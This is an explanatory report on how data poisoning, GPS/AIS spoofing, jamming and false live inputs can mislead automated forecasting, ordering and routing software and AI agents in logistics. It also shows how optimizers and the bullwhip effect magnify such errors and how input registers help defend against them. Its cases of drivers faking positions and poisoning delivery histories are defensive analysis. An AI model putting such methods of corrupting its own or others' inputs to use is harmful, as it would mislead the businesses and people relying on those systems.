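# Data Poisoning and Sensor Spoofing in AI-Run Supply and Logistics Systems

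## How logistics software turns live data into decisions

In data poisoning, someone corrupts the records a model learns from, so that its later outputs are wrong. In sensor spoofing, someone supplies a fake signal or reading, which makes a working instrument report a false value. Both can affect companies that move goods between factories, ports, warehouses and shops, because their software forecasts demand, orders stock and routes vehicles using data that arrives minute by minute. More and more of this software acts without a person approving each step.

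### From a shop sale to the next delivery

In a hypothetical example with round figures, a supermarket chain imports frozen prawns from an overseas processing plant. When a shopper buys a bag, the till records the sale and the shop's stock record drops by one. Overnight, software adds up the sales from all the shops and combines them with data from past seasons and planned promotions to produce a *demand forecast*, an estimate of future sales. The forecast is 100 cases a day for the coming month.

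The chain's central warehouse needs a rule for when to buy more. Its *lead time*, the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods, is 30 days, most of them at sea. It also keeps a *safety stock* of 600 cases, a reserve against a busy month or a late ship. The *reorder point*, the level at which a new order has to go out, is 3,600 cases, which is 30 days of demand at 100 cases a day plus the safety stock. The software compares that level with the *inventory position*, which is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus orders owed to customers. With 1,300 cases in the warehouse, 2,500 on a ship and 200 owed to the shops, the position is 3,600, so the software places an order.

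The size of the reserve comes from a textbook formula. Write *d* for average daily demand, *L* for average lead time, σ for the standard deviation of each (roughly, how far it usually strays from its average), and *z* for a safety factor:

safety stock = *z* × √( *L* × σ<sub>d</sub>² + *d*² × σ<sub>L</sub>² )

If daily sales vary by 40 cases and the lead time by 3 days, the formula gives 613 cases with *z* at 1.65, and the chain rounds this to 600. That value of *z* should prevent a shortage in about 95 of 100 order cycles if the variation follows a normal curve. Under the square root, sales contribute 48,000 and lead time 90,000, so nearly two-thirds of the variance comes from the record of when ships arrived. A defender who guarded only the sales figures would leave the larger term unprotected. Real planners face the same two uncertainties on a bigger scale. Amazon Science's *The evolution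 of Amazon’s inventory planning system* attributes varying lead times to manufacturing capacity, transport times and weather, and describes planning for a network in which one layer of warehouses supplies the next.

The order reaches the plant as an electronic message, and the plant replies with a quantity and a shipping date. The chain's software then records the goods as stock on order based on that reply. The plant uses the order as its demand figure when scheduling labour and raw material. Swings in orders tend to grow as they pass up the supply chain in this way (the bullwhip effect).

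Once the prawns are at sea, a model uses the ship's broadcast position for *arrival-time prediction*. The ship has 1,400 nautical miles left at 14 knots, which will take 100 hours. The model adds 20 hours of waiting, based on earlier calls at this port, and predicts arrival in five days. The software then books a dock crew and a truck for that date. If a temperature sensor inside the refrigerated container logs a reading above the limit, the software sends the load to inspection instead of the warehouse.

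Trucks carry smaller loads from the warehouse to the shops. Each has a tracker that reports its position over the mobile network, and dispatch software combines those positions with traffic data and delivery windows to find the cheapest workable order of stops, a task called *route optimization*. A truck with 15 stops has about 1.3 trillion possible sequences, so the software looks for a good one without trying them all. At the shop, a worker scans the cases in, which raises the stock count, and the shelf is recorded as full again.

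### Satellite positions and ship broadcasts

The ship and the truck each get their position from a satellite receiver. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and Europe's Galileo, consist of satellites that carry precise clocks and continuously broadcast the time and their own orbits. The receiver records when each signal arrives. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the delay gives the distance to the satellite, and the distances to several satellites determine the receiver's position. The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. The receiver therefore solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, and needs at least four satellites to do so. Solving for the clock error also gives accurate time, which is why many devices on the ground set their clocks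 by GNSS.

This calculation does not verify who sent the signal. The operators publish the format of the civilian signals so that anyone can build a receiver, and they do not encrypt them. The signals are also very weak when they reach the ground. A nearby transmitter can drown them out, which is *jamming*, or imitate them, which is *spoofing*. A receiver that accepts the imitation calculates the wrong position or time, even though its arithmetic is correct. Armed forces use encrypted signals that nobody can forge without the key. For civilian users, Galileo has offered a digital signature on its navigation data since July 2025. Receivers built for it can check where that data came from, but the signature does not protect them against jamming.

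Ships report their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A unit on board takes the position from the ship's satellite receiver and broadcasts it by radio with the ship's identity, speed and course. Shore stations and satellites collect the broadcasts, and data companies sell the resulting tracks to ports, shippers and software firms. AIS broadcasts whatever position the receiver gives it, so if a counterfeit signal places the ship at an inland airport, AIS reports the ship there. This has happened to ships in the Black Sea. AIS messages also carry no proof of origin, so an operator can hide a port call by deliberately broadcasting a false position, which is called *self-spoofing*. The arrival-time model receives the same kind of wrong position in both cases, but the error is harder to correct after self-spoofing because the crew will not help, as a crew with a failed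 receiver usually would.

### Errors, false inputs and poisoning

A delivery can go wrong for reasons other than a false position. Suppose one of the chain's trucks is due at a shop at ten o'clock.

| Fault | What happens | What follows in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The driver delivers the prawns and forgets to confirm it. | The load still counts as on the road, and the shop's stock record stays too low. |
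| Jamming | Radio noise drowns the satellite signal, and the tracker has no position to report. | The truck's track shows a gap, or the last known position grows stale. |
| Spoofing | A counterfeit signal leads the tracker to report a place 40 kilometres away. | The predicted arrival slips, and another truck gets the unloading slot. |
| False live input | Someone enters "delivered" in the carrier's system while the truck is still on the motorway. | The stock record includes goods that have not arrived, and the next order goes out late. |
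| Data poisoning | Someone alters months of past delivery records so that the route appears an hour slower than it is. | The retrained model predicts late arrivals even when every live reading is correct. |

The categories overlap. A spoofed truck position is also a *false live input*, because spoofing describes how a reading became false and false live input describes where the falsehood enters, at the moment of decision. Jamming is the easiest deliberate fault to notice because a value goes missing, unless the software fills the gap with an estimate. Honest error often leaves the same trace in the records as fraud, but a check on the goods themselves will catch either, so the defender does not need to determine motive first.

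A false live input is easier to repair than data poisoning because it leaves the model intact. Someone can correct the value and run the calculation again to get the right answer, though a truck may already have gone to the wrong place. A poisoned model produces wrong outputs even from correct inputs, so the company has to find the bad records, remove them and retrain the model. Poisoning also takes longer to discover. The shop's staff can see at ten o'clock that no truck has come, but a forecast that runs a few percent high looks much like any other imperfect forecast. A false live input can also lead to poisoning. If nobody removes this morning's false arrival time from the history, the next round of training will use it as if it were correct.

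### What AI does in this work in 2026

"AI" in logistics covers two kinds of software. The older kind is statistical forecasting and optimization, which produces a number or a plan, such as how many cases to buy, which warehouse should hold them, or which stop comes first. The newer kind is the *agent*, an AI system that takes actions itself and is usually built on a language model. Agents read emails, make phone calls, enter orders and book trucks. Several large operators have described which systems they run and where people are still involved.

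Amazon shows how much the older kind of software can automate. According to Amazon, its supply-chain system forecasts demand for more than 400 million products each day, and more than 20 machine-learning models work together on delivery routes. In Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, Deepak Bhatia, who led the group responsible, described how buying became automatic. After he joined in 2011, the team built algorithms to buy and place stock. It tested them in randomized trials over several months, using the algorithms for some products and the old methods for others. Staff could override the software but seldom did. Someone at a high-level meeting then proposed making whole categories "100% automated". Someone else said that all hell would break loose, but the company went ahead around 2014. By Bhatia's account, more products stayed in stock and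 costs fell.

That account describes the past, and Amazon's present controls may differ. But Amazon Science describes no approval of individual orders after that point, and people could hardly approve each one in a system that tracks over a billion inventory updates a day. People get involved later, when a seller asks why its stock levels have changed. Salal Humair, another of the group's leaders, said that answering such a question took a manual investigation and hundreds of hours of staff time, and that the team was working to make the system easier to explain. Tracing a bad order back to a false input would require the same kind of investigation.

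C.H. Robinson, an American company that arranges freight between shippers and carriers, has gone furthest in describing the newer kind. In March 2026 it reported hundreds of connected agents in its operations, handling pricing, orders, appointments, tracking, arrival predictions and invoices (C.H. Robinson, 2026). Its slides from May describe how staff and software divide the work (C.H. Robinson, 2026). Staff agree a pricing strategy with the customer. When the customer emails for a price, an agent gets one from the pricing software and sends the quote in 32 seconds. Staff then give feedback to improve later quotes. Another agent enters emailed orders into the system in 90 seconds. Software also chooses and requests loading appointments, using models that staff configure for each location. If a pickup is unconfirmed, an agent asks the carrier what happened. The answer then goes into the tracking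 record, the agent works out the next step, or a person takes over.

Jordan Kass, who runs the C.H. Robinson division for customers that outsource all their logistics management, said in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step* that 92% of those customers' shipments are handled unattended. The company has since extended its agents to international freight, where they cut the time for a quote from days to minutes, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

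C.H. Robinson promises "human-in-the-loop governance and oversight" in *Smarter, faster, better with every delivery*, and says customers can see every decision. Seeing a decision is a weaker control than approving it beforehand, and a 32-second reply leaves little time for approval. Staff exercise most of their judgment earlier, when they configure the agents, or later, when they review results and take over exceptions. Because the company is promoting its own product, its account is better evidence of how it has divided the work than of how well that division works when the data is false. The commercial incentive to use the agents is still clear. The company compared truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026 and found that those whose orders and appointments AI handled reached the market 11% faster on average. This is only an association, and the agents may have been given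 easier shipments.

DHL's contract logistics division divides work between software and staff in a similar way. According to DHL (2025), its agents, from the startup HappyRobot, "autonomously handle phone and email interactions". They schedule appointments, call drivers about the status of a transport and coordinate urgent warehouse work. The deployments are meant to handle hundreds of thousands of emails and millions of minutes of calls a year. HappyRobot's agents can also negotiate and pass a conversation to a person, according to Transport and Logistics ME's *DHL Supply Chain Integrates Agentic AI Into New Global Operational Model*, but DHL does not list negotiation among its own uses. Staff handle the exceptions. This is a sensible use of their time, but a case reaches them only after something has marked it as unusual, so nobody reviews a false arrival time that looks ordinary.

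Other systems leave more of the work to people, and Walmart uses both kinds. In Mexico City, its Self-Healing Inventory system automatically moves surplus stock to the stores that need it, and Walmart (2025) credits the system with saving more than $55 million. Elsewhere in the company, employees ask agents for advice about bottlenecks and the best use of resources, then act themselves (CFO Dive, 2026). *Flowr* (2026), a research design for supermarket chains, uses an ordering agent that drafts purchase orders for human review and flags items with uncertain forecasts.

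Agents also produce data for other software. One logistics company told S&P Global (2025) that information its systems previously could not capture now goes to a second agent, which updates the company's platform and feeds its arrival-time predictions. If a carrier's clerk tells an agent by phone that a load left at noon, the next program may use noon as the departure time in its calculations, even if the truck has not moved.

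## How optimization magnifies a false input

An optimizer is software that compares many possible decisions and picks the one with the best predicted result. Given accurate data, it can run a supply chain with less stock and fewer half-empty trucks than a planner with a spreadsheet. Given a false reading, it may do worse than the planner. A system that performs well in normal conditions and fails badly outside them is *brittle*. The argument that optimizing over live data makes a system brittle has four premises:

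- Companies hold smaller reserves when they trust their data.
- An optimizer tends to pick options whose errors make them look good.
- Each decision changes the data that the next one uses.
- Many companies act on the same feed.

If all four conditions hold, one false value can cause a large wrong decision, the company has little spare stock to absorb the error, and its suppliers and competitors may be making the same mistake.

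### Smaller reserves

The supermarket chain in the prawn example needed a safety stock of 613 cases, mostly because its lead time varied by 3 days. Suppose it buys live ship tracking and can see delays early enough to arrange other supplies. Its planner then allows for only 1 day of variation, and the same formula gives 397 cases, a cut of about a third. As long as the tracking is accurate, the chain still avoids a shortage in 95 of 100 order cycles.

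If the positions are false, ships run late without warning and the full 3 days of variation return. The 397 cases then prevent a shortage in only about 86 of 100 cycles, so shortages nearly triple. The planner's arithmetic was correct, but the chain had cut its stock by 216 cases of prawns because it trusted the feed, which was safe only if the feed was accurate.

A reserve of stock can limit the damage from bad ordering decisions. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues tested this with the beer distribution game, a standard classroom exercise in which four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each orders from the next, and both orders and deliveries take time. The researchers fixed customer demand at four cases a week and told everyone so, and the best strategy was to order four cases every week. Orders still swung widely in teams that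 started with no stock, partly because players gave too little weight to goods they had already ordered. Teams that started with 12 cases at each position had a median standard deviation of orders of 3.8, compared with 15.7 for teams without the extra stock, and a median cost of $1,890, compared with $9,151.

The players with extra stock still underweighted goods on order, so the reserve reduced the consequences of the error but not the error itself. The researchers compare this to driving, where someone who follows the next car closely has to brake hard whenever it slows. But their result depends on prices. In the game, a late case cost twice as much as a stored one, and a reserve may not pay for itself where storage is expensive or the goods spoil.

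### The option that looks best

Suppose three carriers would each charge $1,000 for a delivery, including all fees. The company's estimates of these prices are right on average but have a standard deviation of $100. If the optimizer picks the carrier with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $915, so the company will expect to save about $85 but save nothing. With ten equally priced carriers, the lowest estimate averages about $846, so the gap between the estimated and actual price grows as the optimizer has more carriers to choose from.

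Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Random error and choosing the option with the best estimate are enough to produce it, even when the estimates are honest and unbiased. The effect weakens when the options differ in true value, because an option can then rank first by being better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, revised some of their simulated figures but kept that conclusion.

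A false input makes the selection worse. If a clerk leaves a $100 surcharge out of one carrier's record, that carrier wins about 63% of the time instead of a third. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) states more generally that when options carry different biases, the winner is partly selected for its bias. The paper cites the same effect in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize tends to win it. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

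A defender who audits a random sample of carrier records may find an average error close to zero, even though the records behind the system's decisions have much larger errors. The audit should therefore also sample the options the system chose and compare their predicted cost or arrival time with the actual result.

The problem remains even when a model is accurate on past data. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could produce higher employment than random placement. A standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit, still reported gains of around 60%. The optimizer had selected assignments whose benefits the model overestimated. Training separate models to choose and evaluate the assignments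 did not reliably solve this, because both could share the same bias. Of 55 papers the researchers found in *Management Science*, 53 used a model to evaluate decisions in this way.

The simulation shows why a logistics company should not judge a plan by the savings its own software predicts. It does not show that real placement programs fail, and Amazon has since established gains from one in randomized trials, which were a better test because they compared actual results rather than predicted ones.

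Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what the company knew beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If carriers' true prices have a standard deviation of $50 and the errors in the estimates have one of $100, the usual Bayesian calculation keeps only a fifth of each estimate's difference from the average, so an estimate $100 below average counts as $20 below. This corrects the company's expectations, but if every estimate gets the same adjustment, the company still picks the same carrier. The choice can change only if the company knows that some records are less reliable and adjusts those more heavily.

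### A scanning mistake on its way up the chain

An optimizer's decisions affect the data it later receives. If a low forecast leaves a shop with 80 bags of prawns when customers want 100, the till records 80 sales and the next forecast stays low. Suppliers also use orders as data, which causes the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term after noticing that parents bought Pampers at a fairly constant rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated even more.

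Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, list several causes, including bulk ordering, price promotions and buyers who inflate their orders when they expect a shortage. Forecasting can produce the effect even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose a shop keeps a target stock *S*, equal to the lead time *L* multiplied by average demand over the last *p* periods. Each period it replaces what it sold and adjusts for any change in the target:

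*q* = *D* + (*S*<sub>now</sub> − *S*<sub>before</sub>)

Here *q* is the order and *D* is the latest reported demand. Suppose the lead time is 2 periods and the average covers 5 periods. True demand is 100 units every period, but in period 1 a scanning mistake adds 50 sales that never happened.

| Period | Reported demand | Five-period average | Target stock | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
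| 1 | 150 | 110 | 220 | 170 |
| 2 to 5 | 100 | 110 | 220 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 80 |
| 7 onwards | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The 50 false sales raise the order by 70. Fifty of those units replace goods that never left the shop, and the other 20 build up stock for a rise in demand that never occurred. In period 6 the false figure drops out of the average and the order falls by 20. The shop now has 50 units that will be missing from its records until someone counts the shelves.

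Even a quick correction leaves the supplier with distorted orders. If a clerk enters minus 50 in period 2 to cancel the mistake, that period's order falls to 30. The supplier receives an order for 170 and then one for 30, although customers wanted 100 in both periods.

The same result follows from rewriting the rule. Each new period adds the latest demand figure to the average and removes the one from *p* periods earlier, which gives

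*q* = (1 + *L*/*p*) × *D* − (*L*/*p*) × *D*<sub>old</sub>

where *D*<sub>old</sub> is the figure that drops out. In the example, the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.4. A wholesaler that uses this rule and takes the shop's order of 170 as its own demand will order 198. The distributor above it will order 237. By then an error of 50 units has become an excess of 137.

The formula also shows how much ordinary variation grows. If demand in one period is independent of demand in another, the variance of the orders is the variance of demand multiplied by the sum of the squared multipliers:

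(1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

For this shop the ratio is 1.96 + 0.16, or 2.12. Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least this large when the target also includes a safety stock that the shop recalculates from recent data. Their proof allows negative orders, meaning free returns to the supplier, but their simulations suggest that this makes little difference.

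When each company forecasts from the orders it receives, the lower bounds on amplification multiply from one stage to the next. With the same lead time and averaging period at every stage, the variance of the wholesaler's orders is at least 4.5 times that of customer demand. The minimum rises to 9.5 times for the distributor and 20 times for the factory. A 20-fold variance means the factory's typical swing is about four and a half times the customers'.

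A longer average reduces the effect. If the shop averages over 20 periods instead of 5, the false 50 sales add 55 to the order and the variance ratio falls to 1.22, but a real change in demand also takes longer to show up. Longer lead times increase the effect. If the prawn chain used this rule with a lead time of 30 days and a 30-day average, a false 50 cases would add 100 to the order. A company that never updates its target avoids the amplification but cannot follow a real change in demand. AI agents can also add swings of their own. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that small early differences in the agents' orders compound through delayed feedback.

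### When many companies use the same feed

Having many buyers does not eliminate the bullwhip effect. Chen and colleagues show that when several retailers use the same rule, the lower bound on the variance of total orders relative to that of total demand is the same as for one retailer. Pooling does reduce independent errors. If 20 importers each misjudge their needs by typically 10 containers, and their mistakes are unrelated, the total error is typically about 45 containers because many of the mistakes cancel. If all 20 make the same 10-container mistake because they bought the same data, the total error is 200 containers.

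A false report of congestion at one port could lead many importers to send their trucks to a second port. Each importer's decision would be sensible, but the combined traffic would create a real queue there. The software would then react to accurate readings of a problem that the false report created. Buying the data from two vendors does not help if both collect the same AIS broadcasts.

### Why more data usually helps

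The main reply to the brittleness argument is that companies had shortages and gluts long before they had live data, and that better information usually reduces them. The bullwhip model supports the second point. When every stage has customer demand data, each can base its forecasts on that data instead of on the distorted orders of the stage below. The variance of orders then grows more slowly from stage to stage, as this comparison for the same four-stage chain shows.

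| Stage | Variance of orders relative to customer demand, without sharing | With shared demand data |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | at least 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | at least 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | at least 9.53 | 6.28 |
| Factory | at least 20.20 | 9.32 |

Sharing data reduces the swing in orders even when the shared figure is false. With shared data, the 50-unit scanning mistake adds 110 units to the distributor's order instead of 137. But the mistake reaches every stage at once, and all of them base their forecasts on it.

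Experiments with people also found that sharing information helps, though by less than the model might suggest. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran the beer game with 11 teams of four students who knew the range of customer demand but could not see each other's stock. Order variance rose from one stage to the next in 82% of cases, compared with 69% for another 11 teams who saw a live chart of everyone's inventory. Most of the benefit went to the distributor and the factory. Even with the chart, 42 of 44 players still gave too little weight to goods on order.

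The result has held up only partly. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 484 students at two universities. Median order variance was lower at both when players shared inventory data, but the difference was statistically significant only at Wisconsin, where it fell from 30.9 to 19.8 (p = 0.048). The drop at Dallas, from 20.5 to 17.6, could easily have been chance (p = 0.221). A few players placed extremely erratic orders, so the averages are much less informative than the medians.

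These experiments support sharing accurate data, but they do not test what happens when the chart is wrong, because every team saw true inventory figures. The reply is therefore strongest for everyday uncertainty, such as random changes in demand or a supplier guessing at its customers' stock. The brittleness argument is strongest when a false value reaches everyone through a common source and companies have already cut their reserves because they trusted it.

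A company can use live data without accepting all of that risk. The prawn chain could use ship positions to schedule its dock crew but set its safety stock from the dates on which past shipments physically arrived. It would lose some or all of the 216-case saving, but it would have extra stock to draw on when the positions are wrong. How much extra stock to keep depends on how costly a shortage is and how quickly staff would notice a false feed.

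### What cautious optimization protects against

Some optimizers deliberately plan for bad outcomes. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf studied a buyer who must order once, before knowing demand, and who knows only its mean and standard deviation. Scarf looked for the order with the lowest average cost under the worst pattern of demand that fits those two numbers. Write μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, and let η be the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of one unit left over. In the form that Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025), in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, give, the order is

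*q* = μ + σ × (2η − 1) / (2√(η(1 − η)))

Suppose mean demand is 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a missing unit costs $3 and a leftover unit costs $1. Then η is 0.75 and the order is 100 + 20 × 0.577, or about 112 units. The worst demand pattern for this order is about 88 units three-quarters of the time and 135 units the rest. A bound in *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) limits the average cost to about $35, whatever the real pattern, provided the mean and standard deviation are right. Ordering 100 units could cost up to $40 on average.

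*On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) records the objection that such a rule is too conservative because real demand seldom takes only two values. In this example, the rule is only slightly cautious. If the buyer knew that demand was normally distributed, the best order would be 113 units, one more than Scarf's.

The guarantee no longer holds if the mean is false. Suppose a corrupted sales feed reports a mean of 150 when the true mean is still 100, and the standard deviation stays at 20. The rule orders 162 units, and the average cost is at least $62. If the feed reports 50, the rule orders 62 units, and the average cost is at least $115, because shortages cost more than surpluses. The formula adds the mean directly, so a 50-unit error in the mean shifts the order by 50 units.

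Entering a larger standard deviation is not a safe substitute for checking the mean. With a false mean of 50, the formula would need a standard deviation of about 107 to get back to an order of 112. When uncertainty is that large relative to the mean, Scarf's full rule orders nothing. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) extends the rule to a buyer who knows only that the mean lies within some range. That helps if the range contains the true mean, but a range the buyer sets around the falsified figure may exclude it.

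For larger problems such as delivery routes, Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, developed a method with an adjustable level of caution. The planner gives each uncertain input a range and chooses how many inputs the plan must tolerate at their worst values at the same time. If a truck makes 15 stops that normally last 10 minutes each and never more than 16, a plan with no allowance for delay gives the stops 150 minutes, and a plan for the worst case at every stop gives them 240. A plan that allows for 4 slow stops gives them 174. The extra 24 minutes are the *price of robustness*, the efficiency the company gives up on a normal day so that the plan still works when up to 4 stops are slow.

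Planning for 4 slow stops out of 15 is reasonable when delays are unrelated. If one faulty feed understates the time at every stop by 4 minutes, all 15 stops together take 210 minutes and the plan fails, even though each stop stays within its expected range. If the range was also calculated from the false value, the plan may fail at a single stop.

Robust optimization mainly covers changes that happen after a decision, but a falsified record distorts the data before the decision is made. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) separate these two problems in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* and warn that some robust methods give extra weight to extreme data points, which can make corrupted records more influential. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) found that a widely used method does not account for deliberately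 false outliers and proposed a version that tolerates a limited share of them.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) explains that robust statistics deals with corruption before the decision. The field develops estimates that a few bad records cannot move far, and the median is the simplest example. In the scanning example, the five latest demand figures were 100, 100, 100, 100 and 150. Their mean is 110 but their median is 100, so a shop that used the median would have kept its target unchanged and ordered 150 units instead of 170. The remaining excess of 50 units comes from the latest sales figure, which the shop uses without checking it when it replaces what it sold.

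A median also fails when most of the records are false, and it can hide a real jump in demand for several periods. A single live reading may have no other values to average it with. The shop needs an independent source for that figure, such as a shelf count, which a mistake at the till cannot change.

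## Listing the inputs a system trusts and who could falsify them

To protect its software from false data, a company first needs to know which data the software uses to make decisions. An *input register* is a table with one row for each data feed. Each row records who can change the feed, who gains if it is wrong, which decision it affects, how quickly that decision takes effect, whether staff can undo it, and what independent source could reveal the error.

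The register is easier to build from decisions than from a list of databases. Staff pick a recent automatic order and trace every value that went into it. For the prawn order, those values include the warehouse count, the plant's confirmation of goods on the way, the sales forecast and the history of ship arrivals. They also include manually entered settings, such as the safety factor, that someone else could change.

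More people can change a feed than have user accounts. A truck's driver has no password to the dispatch database but decides where the tracker goes, and a stranger in the next lane can affect the tracker's reading with a transmitter.

A second source is independent only if no single error or person could corrupt both sources. The position of a driver's phone and a tap on its "delivered" button are separate records, but the driver controls both. A second source is also more useful if it exposes an error before the error causes harm. A thermometer reading at the warehouse door can stop a spoiled load from reaching the shops, while a stock count three weeks after a false entry can only end a shortage that has already begun.

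### A register for a grocery distributor

A fictional distributor supplies groceries to independent shops from one warehouse. It uses software to reorder stock and dispatch trucks, and a language-model agent to deal with carriers. Its input register lists eight feeds.

| Feed | Who can change it | Who gains if it is wrong | Decision it affects | Speed, and whether staff can undo it | Independent source |
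|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck positions | Drivers, the tracker company, anyone transmitting nearby | A driver who wants more work or an unrecorded stop; a cargo thief | Which truck gets the next load | Minutes; staff can usually redirect the truck | Scan at the depot or shop gate |
| Ship positions (AIS) | The ship's operator, an intruder on its network, a state that interferes with satellite signals | An operator hiding a port call | Dock crews, trucks, replacement purchases | Hours to days; yes, until someone buys replacement goods | The port terminal's berthing record |
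| Supplier shipping notices | The supplier's staff and software | A late supplier that faces a penalty | Whether to order more | Immediate; a replacement takes 30 days | The port's record of receiving the container |
| Shop orders | Shop staff, anyone with a shop's login | A shop that expects rationing and asks for extra | Forecasts and purchases | Overnight; yes, until the supplier ships | Till sales and a shelf count |
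| Warehouse stock record | Warehouse staff | A thief covering a loss; a worker saving time | When to reorder | Overnight; the shortage lasts until someone counts | A count by staff who did not make the entries |
| Container temperature log | The carrier, the sensor's supplier | A carrier that would have to pay for a spoiled load | Whether to inspect the load | Immediate; no, once people have eaten the food | The warehouse's own thermometer |
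| Carrier calls and emails | Anyone with the phone number or address | A late carrier; a cargo thief | Arrival times, and which truck may collect a load | Seconds; no, once the load has left | A call to a number already on file |
| Past delivery times | Everyone who supplies live records, and staff who edit the history | A driver who wants an easier schedule | Route times and safety stock | Months; staff must retrain the model | Gate records kept outside the training data |

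The "who gains" column is the hardest to fill in because companies tend to think first of hackers and competitors, while documented cases involve a wider group of people.

### Drivers who want more work

In 2020, smartphones appeared in trees near Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops in the Chicago suburbs. *Amazon drivers are hanging smartphones in trees to get more work* (2020), a Bloomberg report in The Star, explained that contract drivers synced their own phones with the ones in the trees and waited nearby. A phone close to the station seemed to receive offers a split second before rival drivers' phones. The work paid about $15 a delivery before expenses, according to Inverse's *Amazon wasted no time in squashing delivery drivers' hack*, and some people reportedly ran several phones and passed offers to other drivers for a cut.

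Each phone could report its own position correctly, but the software wrongly assumed that the driver was in the same place. A receiver that verified the satellite signal's origin would still have accepted the reading, because nobody needed to counterfeit the signal. The register should therefore record both the reading the software receives ("the phone is at the shop") and what the software infers from it ("the driver is at the shop").

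Amazon told Bloomberg that waiting outside a shop was not an effective way to get jobs. According to Inverse, drivers who had used the trick reportedly got less work soon afterwards, and people farther away got more offers. If Amazon had reduced the advantage of being closest, it removed the reason to cheat without having to check anyone's position. Such a change would probably make some drivers travel farther to each pickup.

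Some ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia falsified their GPS positions. The ride-hailing company Grab (2018) said that it gave each booking to the nearest driver and paid incentives based on completed jobs, and that some drivers and organized groups used fake-GPS software to collect money for trips that never took place. Police in Jakarta arrested 12 suspects, of whom ten were registered Grab drivers and two helped them by placing orders, according to The Jakarta Post's *12 people suspected of placing fake orders on ride hailing app* (2018), which put the company's loss at 600 million rupiah ($44,700) over three months.

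The practice extended well beyond that group. The South China Morning Post's *Who pays when Indonesian ride-sharing fraud goes full throttle?* reported a survey in which 61% of Indonesian ride-hailing drivers knew others who had committed fraud. Grab estimated that up to 20% of rides in Southeast Asia were fake. Both figures cover several kinds of fraud, so the share involving a false position is smaller. At Grab's rival Gojek, the largest daily bonus for a motorcycle driver was 200,000 rupiah, about $14.

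Gojek's drivers also deliver food and parcels. *‘Ghost Accounts,’ ‘Joki Accounts’ and ‘Account Therapy’* examines why some of them cheat. Mustika and Savirani interviewed drivers in Yogyakarta and joined an open online group of more than 28,000 members, where drivers shared tips and modified apps. Such an app could make a driver at home appear to be working and help them earn bonuses sooner. Drivers had come to depend on bonuses as the rate per kilometre fell, while the company made the bonuses harder to earn. Drivers also could not see how the company's software ranked them. Mustika and Savirani interpret the cheating partly as resistance and partly as a way to get by.

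The companies tried to detect the apps. Tempo's *Grab Indonesia Launches `Anti Tuyul` Feature* (2018) reports that Grab blocked drivers who used fake-GPS software until they deleted it. Gojek gave drivers seven days to remove the software before they lost their bonuses, and ended their contracts after another 21 days. Yet Mustika and Savirani found new versions still circulating in 2020. The South China Morning Post reported Grab's statement that a programme of tips from drivers had helped cut fraud by 80% in a year. Detection can evidently reduce cheating, but someone will have a reason to try again as long as bonuses depend on a position that the driver controls.

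### Drivers who want privacy

A driver can also corrupt a feed without meaning to manipulate the dispatch software. In August 2012, a driver near Newark airport in New Jersey was running a GPS jammer in a company pickup truck to block his employer's tracker. The jammer disrupted a system the airport was testing, which uses ground stations to correct GPS readings and guide landing aircraft. Inside GNSS's *FCC Fines Operator of GPS Jammer That Affected Newark Airport GBAS* reports that an agent of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator, traced the signal to the truck a day after receiving a complaint. Finding another trucker's jammer on the nearby turnpike had taken from March 2009 to April 2011.

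The FCC proposed a fine of $31,875 in August 2013. It settled in 2016 for $2,360 and suspended the rest on condition that the driver did not offend again, according to CommLawBlog's *Justice for Jersey Jetway GPS Jammer* (2016). In a similar case in Newark in 2018, agents traced interference to a van leased to its driver's employer. Inside Towers' *NJ Resident to Pay FCC $5,000 to Settle GPS Interference Case* (2019) reports that the driver agreed to pay $5,000 but gives no motive.

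Inside GNSS reported about five interference events a day at Newark, mostly on weekdays, from jammers passing on the turnpike. Only a couple significantly affected the landing system. The US government's *Information About GPS Jamming* states that the ban on jammers has no exemption for businesses or vehicles, and lists 2013 fines of $144,000 and $125,000 for two companies that used signal jammers at their own worksites.

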